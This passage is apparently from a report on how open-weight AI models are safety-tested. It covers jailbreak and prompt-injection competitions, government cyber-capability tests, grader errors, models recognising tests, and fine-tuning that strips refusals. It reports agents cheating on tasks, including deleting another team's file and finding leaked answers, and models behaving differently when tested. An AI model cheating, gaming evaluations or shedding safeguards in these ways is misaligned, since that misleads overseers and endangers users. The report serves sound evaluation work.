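Passing a report on to people who have built on the model is harder. A flaw in a popular Llama model may also be in thousands of derivatives, made by people Meta has never dealt with. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which some of the people behind the OLMo exercise helped to write, proposes a standard form for reports, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a shared centre to send each report to all the affected companies. Such a centre could reach large companies fairly easily, but it would have more trouble finding a volunteer who fine-tuned the model two years ago and no longer works on it.

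### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more testers than a developer could hire. Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long competition in spring 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants tried to make 22 anonymous models carry out 44 forbidden behaviours, such as revealing secrets. Many of the models could use simulated tools, and in some tasks participants had to hide an instruction in material the model would read, such as a log file.

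An automated judge decided whether each attempt had worked. The UK institute helped calibrate the judge and reviewed every appeal by hand. The contest paid 161 people a total of $171,800.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of test results, gives the figures for a larger round in November 2026.

| | Spring 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8 March to 6 April | 16 to 27 November |
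| Participants | Thousands | 4,508 |
| Models | 22 | 26 tested, 24 ranked |
| Attempts | 1.8 million conversations | 5.7 million messages |
| Successful breaks | 62,000 | 157,308 |
| Breaks per attempt | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The lower rate in 2026 does not show that models have become safer, because Gray Swan changed how it counted attempts. It counted each conversation as an attempt in 2025 and each message in 2026. If a participant broke a model with the tenth message of a conversation, the success rate would be 100% by the first method and 10% by the second. The share of conversations that ended in a break may well have been higher in 2026, although the models and tasks also differed between the two years.

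Comparisons within one round are more informative. In 2025, attempts succeeded in 1.5% of conversations with the most resistant model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 6.5% of those with the least resistant, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Gray Swan named 15 of the 22 models, and the three with the highest rates were all open-weight. But Cohere's Command R, also open-weight, had a lower rate (3.7%) than OpenAI's closed o3-mini (4.2%). In November 2026, the rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's family of open-weight models.

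Participants in the 2025 round broke every model many times, including the strongest, and found ways to produce every behaviour. The top five competitors each had 924 unique breaks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. If a unique break means one behaviour in one model, 968 were possible, and each of the five achieved about 95% of them.

In November 2026, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, even though participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. A low average rate is therefore some evidence about the risk from casual misuse, but little evidence about the risk from a skilled person with time to spare. The rates also partly reflect which models participants choose to attack and how long they keep trying.

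In 2025, the companies that sponsored the prizes received the full set of attacks from the competition, which they can use to test their next models. Gray Swan also uses attacks from its competitions in its tracker's tests. It has held 19 competitions since September 2024, covering 147 models, and paid more than $1 million in prizes.

The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that checks whether models cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, a model asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but outsiders also can't repeat the tests, even on an open model.

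### Official tests before the weights are public

Competitions usually test models that are already available, but government institutes sometimes test an open model before its weights are public. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testing institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

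One test measured how far models could get towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills in June, scored 24%. Kimi never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

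The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The leading American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two best closed models. With only ten attempts, the Wilson interval for Kimi's success rate runs from about 2% to 40%, so the average number of steps is a better basis for comparing the models. The one success still shows that Kimi can complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi can attack small, poorly defended company systems without human help once someone directs it and gives it access. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was put there deliberately, so a well-run company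 would be a harder target.

To measure the most the closed American models could do, the institutes switched off their external safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results put Kimi well behind the American models in ability, but they don't show that it was the less dangerous product if someone wanted to misuse it.

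Testing so early meant using a hosted version of Moonshot's model, and the way it was hosted limited what the institutes could run. Their estimate of Kimi's overall hacking ability depended on the V8 test alone. They could do more once the weights were released, but by then anyone else would have them too. Four days also gave Moonshot very little time to change anything. The assessment contains no recommendation on whether the release should go ahead.

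The results were more useful to people who defend computer networks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) discusses an earlier comparison in which the UK institute warned that defenders had only a short time before the hacking skills of the best closed models became available without the same safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the warning came from the institute and fits the gap of a few months that other researchers have measured.

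### Arena's ranking of open-weight agents

The most direct recent comparison of open models' safety comes from Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is best known for ranking models by users' votes in blind comparisons. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added an Alignment Index in October 2026 that uses real sessions with AI agents to count failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is finished.

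Arena's first ranking of agents' safety followed on 3 December. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Arena went through 180,000 real conversations between users and AI models and picked out 735 harmful requests that a model should refuse, involving hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each of 15 open-weight models received every request five times, in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether the tested model had helped.

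On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often, in 3.6% of runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash came last with 44.2%. These differences are too large to be chance. Even if the five runs of each request are counted as one observation, the margin of error for Kimi is about two percentage points.

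On average, 28.8% of the requests succeeded at least once in five runs, so testing each request only once can miss some successes. The runs were separate attempts with no follow-up, so the figure doesn't measure whether models give way when someone keeps asking, although 凤凰网 presents it that way.

If every run had an independent 15% chance of success, about 56% of requests (1 − 0.85⁵) would succeed at least once in five runs. The actual figure is about half that, so the failures must be concentrated on certain requests. Averaging strong and weak models together explains part of the difference, but the same pattern appears within a single model. M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% success rate per run, which would give about 95% if the runs were independent, but the actual figure was 68.3%. It refused nearly a third of the requests all five times.

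When a model complied with a request at least once, it did so in 2.6 of the five runs on average. This helps developers somewhat, because a weakness that recurs on the same requests is easier to find and train away than one that appears at random.

The models complied with requests for help with fraud more often (18.9%) than with requests for help with hacking (11.6%). They complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused after it had already taken some action. That action may have been harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but a tester who read only the final message would not know whether it was.

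A company choosing a model could use this ranking to rule out the worst ones. The ranking doesn't show whether open models are less safe than closed ones, because Arena has not yet tested any closed models this way, though it plans to. Arena also calls the ranking a preview. The compliance rate doesn't measure whether a model also refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first.

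Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a ranking designed to avoid this problem. The index, launched two days before Arena's, measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when prompts use common tricks. In 2024, the company found that Reflection 70B was worse than its parent model.

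### Who does the testing and who pays

Academics write most of the published research that depends on open weights. Miller and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the papers in their sample had at least one university author and about half had at least one company author. Companies' real share of the work is probably higher, because they are less likely to publish. American organisations contributed to 64% of the papers and Chinese ones to 38%.

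Universities also publish some of the most open test results. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page includes individual answers from 81 models to 400 harmful requests. Anyone who doubts a score can read the answers and mark them again, which is impossible with Gray Swan's private questions. But the requests in this version are direct, while the original HarmBench also disguised them with 16 attack methods. The page lists the test as saturated, so it no longer separates the best models well.

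Government institutes test models mainly for dangers to national security. They may spend weeks testing how well a Chinese model can hack without checking whether it gives teenagers bad advice about dieting. The public depends on universities, charities and companies with a commercial interest for that kind of testing.

AI developers pay for much of the commercial work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the 2025 competition and received its data. However, participants could not easily favour a sponsor, because the models were anonymous during the contest. Gray Swan also sells security services to developers and other companies. In December 2026, it added a result to its tracker for a Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of its own line of protected models. Readers should know that the tester has a product in the comparison, although that doesn't make the result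 wrong.

Hosting companies also test models. Ubicloud compared leading open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8 and described how an added layer of safeguards can improve the open models. Ubicloud rents out computers for open models, so it would benefit from that conclusion. It disclosed that Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models compared, also helped run the study and write it up. An outsider could repeat the published benchmarks with a different assistant.

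Funding helps explain which models get tested. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, set out to measure how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get dangerous help from a model. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the first round covered four closed models and no open ones. Two withstood the attacks, while the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be broken for under $300. The four newest reports on Gray Swan's tracker in early December were also about closed models.

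Testers mostly choose new open models from well-known developers. This is partly reasonable, since so few models account for most downloads that a few dozen good tests can be relevant to a great many users. But many of the most downloaded models are small and sort text or help with searches, and competitions built around chatbots and agents don't cover them.

Derivatives get even less attention. Arena's safety ranking covers only 15 models and Stanford's page covers 81, while Hugging Face hosts millions. The Georgetown study included only models from the original developers. Someone who downloads a volunteer's compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro can look up the original's 8.4% compliance rate, but that rate may not apply to the copy. To find out, they will probably have to run the 735 requests themselves, if Arena releases them.

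## How far can the tools and the test results be trusted?

A company that downloads a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro can test it with free tools and have a compliance rate within hours, but that rate may be wrong. Few toolmakers have shown that their tools work, and many have stopped updating them. Even a good tool gives a misleading result if the model was trained on the test questions or a poor grader marks the answers.

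### Evidence that the tools work

A safety tool can fail because people find it too hard to use, or because using it correctly makes no difference. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, looked for evidence on both points in publications about 226 tools for responsible AI, including software, questionnaires and detailed guides. They found evidence on either point for only 82 tools (36.3%). The paper gives the number without evidence as 151, but this is evidently a mistake for 144, which is 226 − 82 and matches the paper's figure of 63.7%.

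Even 36% is generous, because the researchers counted a hypothetical case study, in which the toolmaker describes how someone might use the tool, the same as a trial in a real organisation. They report how closely two of them agreed when sorting tools by user and by stage of development, but not when judging whether a tool had evidence behind it. On the other hand, they looked for checks that the toolmakers had done before publication, so a tool without any may have done well in later studies.

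Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that toolmakers test both new and existing tools. Most tools lack a test like the one for Bloom, in which researchers made ordinary models behave oddly and checked whether the tool detected it. Because the researchers knew the right answer, the test could show whether the tool was wrong.

### What "inactive" means

Tools can also stop being maintained. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 free tools that test whether a model still works when its input is noisy or has been manipulated. On 21 January 2026, five were active, meaning their main code had changed in the previous 180 days. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had made it read-only. The researchers estimate that half of such projects become inactive within about 3.4 years and that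 30% are still active after five.

A tool's popularity doesn't reliably show whether it is being maintained. CleverHans, a library for testing models by attacking them, had more than 6,400 stars on GitHub (users add a star to bookmark or recommend a project) but no code changes in those 180 days.

Fairness tools have a similar problem, although the numbers are less certain. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) state in the summary of *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* that 53% of projects become inactive within three years, but the rest of the paper doesn't show how they got this figure. They class 62.7% of the projects as inactive at the time of the study, whatever their age, and 32.2% as active. The paper gives the number of projects as 50, 61 and 62 in different places. The researchers used a classifier trained on other software projects to identify inactive ones,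 so some of the labels may be wrong.

An inactive tool may still work, and someone may still maintain it. A fairness toolkit that nobody has touched since 2023 can still calculate demographic parity correctly, because the formula hasn't changed. But the toolkit may not run with current versions of the software it depends on, and security holes in it may go unfixed. Red teaming tools go out of date faster, because developers train new models to resist old attacks. A model that passes a set of attacks from 2023 may fail against newer ones.

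Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that an AI bill of materials should list the exact version of each testing tool, the versions of the software it ran with, and whether anyone still maintained the tool. These details would help someone repeat an old test, but not judge whether it was still hard enough.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model can score well on a test because the questions and answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers rarely disclose this overlap, so outsiders have to infer it, for example by comparing results on public and private questions. *How far behind are open models* found that open models trail closed ones by almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, which suggests that the effect is large.

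Contamination probably explains only part of that difference. *How far behind are open models* lists several reasons why the private tests may exaggerate the gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly. The questions in one supposedly private test, ARC-AGI, pass through the closed developers' servers during testing. OpenAI funded another, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Even so, the gap changed in much the same way over time on both kinds of test, so public tests are still informative.

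Answers can also leak during a test, even if the test was kept secret and the model never saw the answers in training. An AI agent may find them on the internet or in a file that the testers forgot to remove. CAISI discovered that agents had found an answer to a task in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it.

Testers can catch cheating by reading the transcripts, but CAISI had too many for people to read, so it used Inspect to build a system of AI reviewers. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes that system. CAISI also advises testers to close loopholes in their tasks and tell the model clearly what it may not do. The examples of cheating that CAISI has published from its own tests are good evidence that the problem is real, but they don't show how many cases the reviewers missed.

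### Graders that get the answers wrong

Many testers use a small open model to grade the answers because it is free, runs on one graphics card and doesn't change. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight AI graders the same 900 responses from two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. All eight had the same instructions to label each response a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish.

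| Grader | Compliance rate reported for Qwen2.5 | Compliance rate reported for Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

Switching from the first grader to the last would have raised Qwen2.5's reported rate of compliance with harmful requests from one in a hundred to one in four. The three smallest graders labelled most of the harmful answers as evasions, apparently because a harmless-looking framing misled them. Size doesn't fully explain the differences between graders, since gpt-oss-20b labelled slightly more answers as compliant than the much larger gpt-oss-120b did.

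Testers usually check a grader by measuring how often it agrees with a better one, but this can completely miss a fault. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of Gemma's 900 responses as compliance, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of them. Gemini had labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a program that called everything a refusal would have agreed with it almost as often.

Four people also labelled samples of the responses. Their labels implied compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen2.5 and 28.2% for Gemma, far above the 16.5% and 14.9% implied by Gemini's labels for the same samples. The human labels are imperfect too, since when two of the people labelled the same responses, they agreed on 85% for Qwen2.5 and 79% for Gemma.

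Graders can also find too much harm. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an AI grader's verdicts with human labels in 5,000 decisions. People found harm in 146 cases. The grader caught 70 of these and wrongly flagged 233 others, so it would have reported a harm rate of 6.1%, compared with the human figure of 2.9%. Particular words triggered most of the false alarms. About 94% of the grader's yes-or-no verdicts were correct, but labeling every case harmless would have been correct 97% of the time.

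A tester who has people label a sample can correct for such errors, much as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests:

true rate ≈ (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

In this example, the false alarm rate is 233 out of 4,854 harmless cases, or 4.8%, and the recall is 70 out of 146, or 47.9%. The formula gives (6.06 − 4.80) ÷ (47.9 − 4.80), or 2.9%. This necessarily matches the human figure because the error rates come from the same data. The formula is useful for new responses marked by the same grader, but only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on them. A new model with a different writing style could change those rates. The formula also can't correct the results of a grader that never uses the compliance label.

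Bin Safi proposes a check that takes less work: publishing how many responses received each label. A count of 180 evasions and no compliance is a good reason to read some of the evasions. When several graders label the same responses, a rule can flag any grader that uses a label no more than a third as often as competent graders do. The rule correctly flagged a small Mistral model that had not been used to design it, and did not wrongly flag two larger graders.

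But the rule applies only when other graders use the label for at least 10% of responses. In a further test on a safer model, compliance was below 10%, so the rule gave no warning, although the same three small graders had again missed most of the harmful answers. A false zero is most likely to reassure people about a model like this, so testers still need to read some responses themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

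A safety test is meant to predict how a model will behave with real users, which is harder if the model can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with the four open ones at about 0.8.

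These scores show what models can do when asked directly, but a model may never consider the question during an ordinary test. The scores also depend on the transcripts, since models tended to think conversations written by one of Anthropic's Claude models were real, whichever model was judging. Li and colleagues partly correct for this.

Small open models are worse at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

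In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of 15 models for signs that the models recognised tests. These signs grew steadily stronger in larger models. However, the researchers left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because they didn't fit the trend, which makes the trend a weak basis for predicting how well a new model will recognise tests.

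Some of this apparent recognition only reflects how tests usually look. The best score fell to 0.622 when Nayan and colleagues formatted some everyday requests like exam questions and put some test questions in a casual style.

It matters more whether models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models, with and without a statement about the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both statements reduced compliance, so the results don't show that models behave well only when they think someone is watching. Calling the situation hypothetical made almost no difference on average but raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Nayan and colleagues conclude that tests make models look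 safer than they are, but their results are mixed.

Li and colleagues want testers to publish how recognisable each test is alongside its results, and their free software can measure this for any test that runs on Inspect. The measurement is a useful warning, but readers can't work out from it how far to adjust the score. Testers can also make their tests more realistic, but when researchers did this with Petri's programming tasks, the rate of cheating hardly changed.

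Open weights allow a more direct check, because researchers can find the internal activity linked to recognition, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Nayan and colleagues tried this on small Gemma models. Adjusting that activity changed the results on three tasks, while random changes of the same kind did not. The method is promising, but a result from such small models may not hold for one as large as Kimi.

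### Tests that underestimate a model

A model may also score poorly because of how the testers used it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a short prompt that its developer recommends. The prompt only tells the model to give an explanation, an answer and its level of confidence. On one of these tests, all five models compared scored between 97.1% and 100%, so the prompt could affect the result more than the choice of model did.

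The set-up probably matters even more for agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, complain that standard programming tests give a model little more than a command line and a fixed amount of text. Developers train their models to work inside fuller programs such as Claude Code. They point out that such tests suggest AI can't yet move an application from one programming language to another, even though an AI model had already done this for Bun, a large software project.

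For most users, underestimating a model's abilities means choosing the wrong model. This error is more serious in a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that fails to build a working attack with poor tools may succeed with better ones.

A sensible precaution is to use the developer's recommended settings and first try to reproduce one of its published scores. CAISI did both with DeepSeek V4 Pro, checking its score on a set of difficult science questions. A match shows that the model is running properly, but it is little evidence that the testers have given an agent the right tools. Brand and Lambert would test each model in the program that suits it best, with prompts written for it. That should show more of what the model can do, but the score then also depends on the program. Ideally, testers should publish results from both the standard set-up and the one that suits the model best.

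### Entering only the best version

A developer can get a misleading score on a fair test by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions on Arena, whose main leaderboard is based on users' votes. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025.

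A company that tests many versions of a model and reports only the highest score can benefit from luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the true value, so the company gains about 20 points without improving anything. A small developer that enters one version doesn't get this advantage.

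Arena rejected much of the criticism. It replied that its policy on private testing was public, and that a company that tries many versions and releases the one people prefer has made a more popular model. This is a fair answer if the versions differ in quality. New votes after the release will also gradually remove the part of the score that was due to luck. But the answer doesn't hold if the company releases a different model from the one people voted for.

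Meta advertised second place on the Arena leaderboard for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but an "experimental chat version" with unpublished weights had earned that score. When Arena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was a different version. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

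Singh and colleagues want Arena to limit the number of private versions, stop companies from withdrawing scores and disclose every version tested. A limit should work, since testing three versions instead of 27 cuts the bonus in the example from 20 points to about 8. For open models, an even simpler rule is to rank only files that the public can download. This worked in the second test of Maverick, where the problem was obvious as soon as Arena ranked the downloadable version.

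### Secret tests and the dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

Anyone can check a public test for bad questions, but developers can also train on it. Developers can't train on a secret test, like those on Gray Swan's tracker, but outsiders can't check its questions. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows how much can depend on whether a test is public or secret.

DeepSeek's own results put the open-weight model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some of CAISI's scores explain the difference:

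| Test | Access to the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly secret | 46% | 63% | 79% |
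| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | Secret | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 nearly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and did much worse on the last three. Memorisation could explain part of this pattern, but V4 also did badly on the hacking test, which is public too. DeepSeek had left the last three tests out of its own report, so the choice of tests mattered as well as their secrecy.

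CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. This difference multiplies the odds by about 3.1, so Opus should solve about 76% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

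Brand and Lambert object that the last three tests in the table account for most of the gap. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and V4 took only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning. If the weights applied only to the nine tests that V4 took, the last three tests made up half of the total. CAISI also ran only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest. Brand and Lambert point to an Epoch AI index that uses a similar method with different tests and gives a gap of three to seven months. Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

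CAISI doesn't seem to have replied directly to its critics. It had already said that it chose its tests before seeing the results, which is a good answer to any suspicion that it picked tests to make V4 look bad. But that doesn't show that PortBench is a good test, and outsiders can't check whether it is. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2 but kept PortBench secret, and V4's hacking score was still an estimate. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored only 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

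The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest, since nobody in the dispute thinks V4 had caught up with the best models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper puts V4 about three to six months behind them. Someone choosing a model would learn more from the scores for their own kind of work than from a single estimate of the gap in months.

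A tester that keeps its questions secret can make its results easier to check by publishing sample questions and the scoring code, letting a second institute run the secret questions, and releasing those questions once they are no longer in use. There is little evidence yet on how well such arrangements work. They should be easier with open models, because the tester can run the weights on its own computers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and the questions never reach the developer.

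CAISI also has an interest in the result. It is part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. When NIST published an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This interest makes a secret test that only CAISI can run less convincing, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI publishes more of its method than many companies do. A British institute's results on the same questions would help.

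### Who owns the tools and pays the testers

Commercial interests raise similar doubts. In March 2026, OpenAI announced it was buying Promptfoo, a company whose free tool lets developers compare models and search them for weaknesses. OpenAI planned to build the technology into its platform for business agents and said it would continue the open-source project. Companies that use Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and open-weight ones now depend on a tool that belongs to OpenAI.

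OpenAI could gain without falsifying anything, by first updating the tests that matter to its own customers or by being slow to support a rival's new model. There is no evidence that it has done either. Outsiders can read the code and would probably notice a crude attempt to favour OpenAI, but they would have more trouble noticing that a useful test was missing.

The open-source licence offers some protection, since anyone can copy the code and develop it independently. But somebody would have to maintain the copy, and Mim and colleagues found that the most stable fairness projects came from industry and other organisations outside universities. A tool without a rich owner may be more neutral but is more likely to become inactive. Anthropic transferred Petri to a non-profit, Meridian Labs, to try to keep the tool both neutral and maintained, which will succeed only if Meridian Labs can keep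 paying for the work.

Evaluators have a related problem when their customers are the companies they test. Arena, like Gray Swan, sells services to developers whose models it ranks. An evaluator known for false scores would soon lose business, so money is more likely to influence which models it tests and which results it publishes than the scores themselves. Disclosing these business ties helps readers allow for that influence, but it doesn't give evaluators a reason to run unprofitable tests.

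Comparing results from organisations with different interests is the best protection available against bias. A company comparing an OpenAI model with an open-weight one could send the same requests through Promptfoo and through Inspect, which belongs to a government institute, and use graders from two different developers. If the results differ, it should read the responses the graders disagree on before choosing a model.

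## Do safety tests still hold after a model has been modified?

A safety test measures one set of weights in one set-up, which includes the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use and any filters around it. Fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro changes the weights, while adding web search changes only the set-up. After either change, the published compliance rate is a guess at the new system's rate.

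Results can differ even between two versions from the same developer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a near-final version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while the model card gives results for the released version. In the paper, a copy fine-tuned for biology scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but in the model card o3 scored highest. A one-point difference means little, but a copy fine-tuned by a third party can differ from the original model far more than these two versions did from each other.

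*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the models in use differ more from the tested model with each generation of derivatives.

### Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A bank might fine-tune an open model on 20,000 customer questions, each with a helpful answer. The data contains no harmful requests, so the training never rewards the model for refusing them. The same weights contribute to many kinds of answer, so adjustments that improve the model's explanations of mortgages can also change its response to a request for malware. Because every example rewards answering, the change may well make the model more likely to comply.

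A simple calculation illustrates how uneven the effect could be. Suppose each harmful request has a score, s, for how strongly the model tends to refuse it, the chance of a refusal is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), and fine-tuning lowers every score by 1.5.

| Request | Score before | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatantly harmful | 6 | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Harmful but reworded | 3 | 95% | 82% |
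| Ambiguous | 1 | 73% | 38% |

If the bank tested only blatant requests, it would conclude that almost nothing had changed. Real fine-tuning doesn't lower every score by the same amount, but the example is a good reason to test requests that the parent model refused only some of the time.

### What researchers have measured

From 2023 onwards, researchers showed that a small amount of further training could undo a model's refusal training. Some used deliberately harmful data, while others found that ordinary, widely used datasets could also weaken a model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the latter result among the risks of accidents. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

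The situation has not improved much since. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that the methods for protecting open-weight models are immature and that people can reverse them with very little data. Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. They add that merging models, compressing them or removing parts of them can also impair safety, although researchers have studied these changes less than fine-tuning.

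An attacker may not need to do any training. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of available text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, ran a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse. The models did poorly overall, and open-weight models modified to remove refusals had almost no guardrails left.

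Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models take so much computing power and skill to fine-tune and run that the risk from dangerous modified versions comes mainly from well-resourced groups. However, they also recognise that one such group can share its modified copy with everyone else. The difficulty of fine-tuning therefore limits how many people can make a dangerous version more than how many can get one.

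Closed models are not immune. Several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite attacked models through the services that let customers fine-tune them.

The main difficulty for an honest fine-tuner such as the bank is that the effect of fine-tuning on refusals varies. Casper and colleagues note that the damage from a deliberate attack depends strongly on the content of the fine-tuning data. The same is probably true of accidental damage, so the bank can't rely on a standard figure and has to measure how much its own model's refusals have weakened.

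### What developers test before release

Developers could do some of this work before they release a model, but few report doing so. RAND, an American research organisation, published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* in May 2026. In it, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, which miss the risks that open release adds. They propose four approaches for open-weight models, and they reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family's evaluations met all four, and most met none.

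A total like this shows that the problem is general but not which safeguards are missing. An earlier review by Casper and colleagues (Casper also worked on the RAND paper) looked for five specific kinds of safeguard. They chose the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, and checked the documentation for each organisation's most popular model.

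| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing what happens after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
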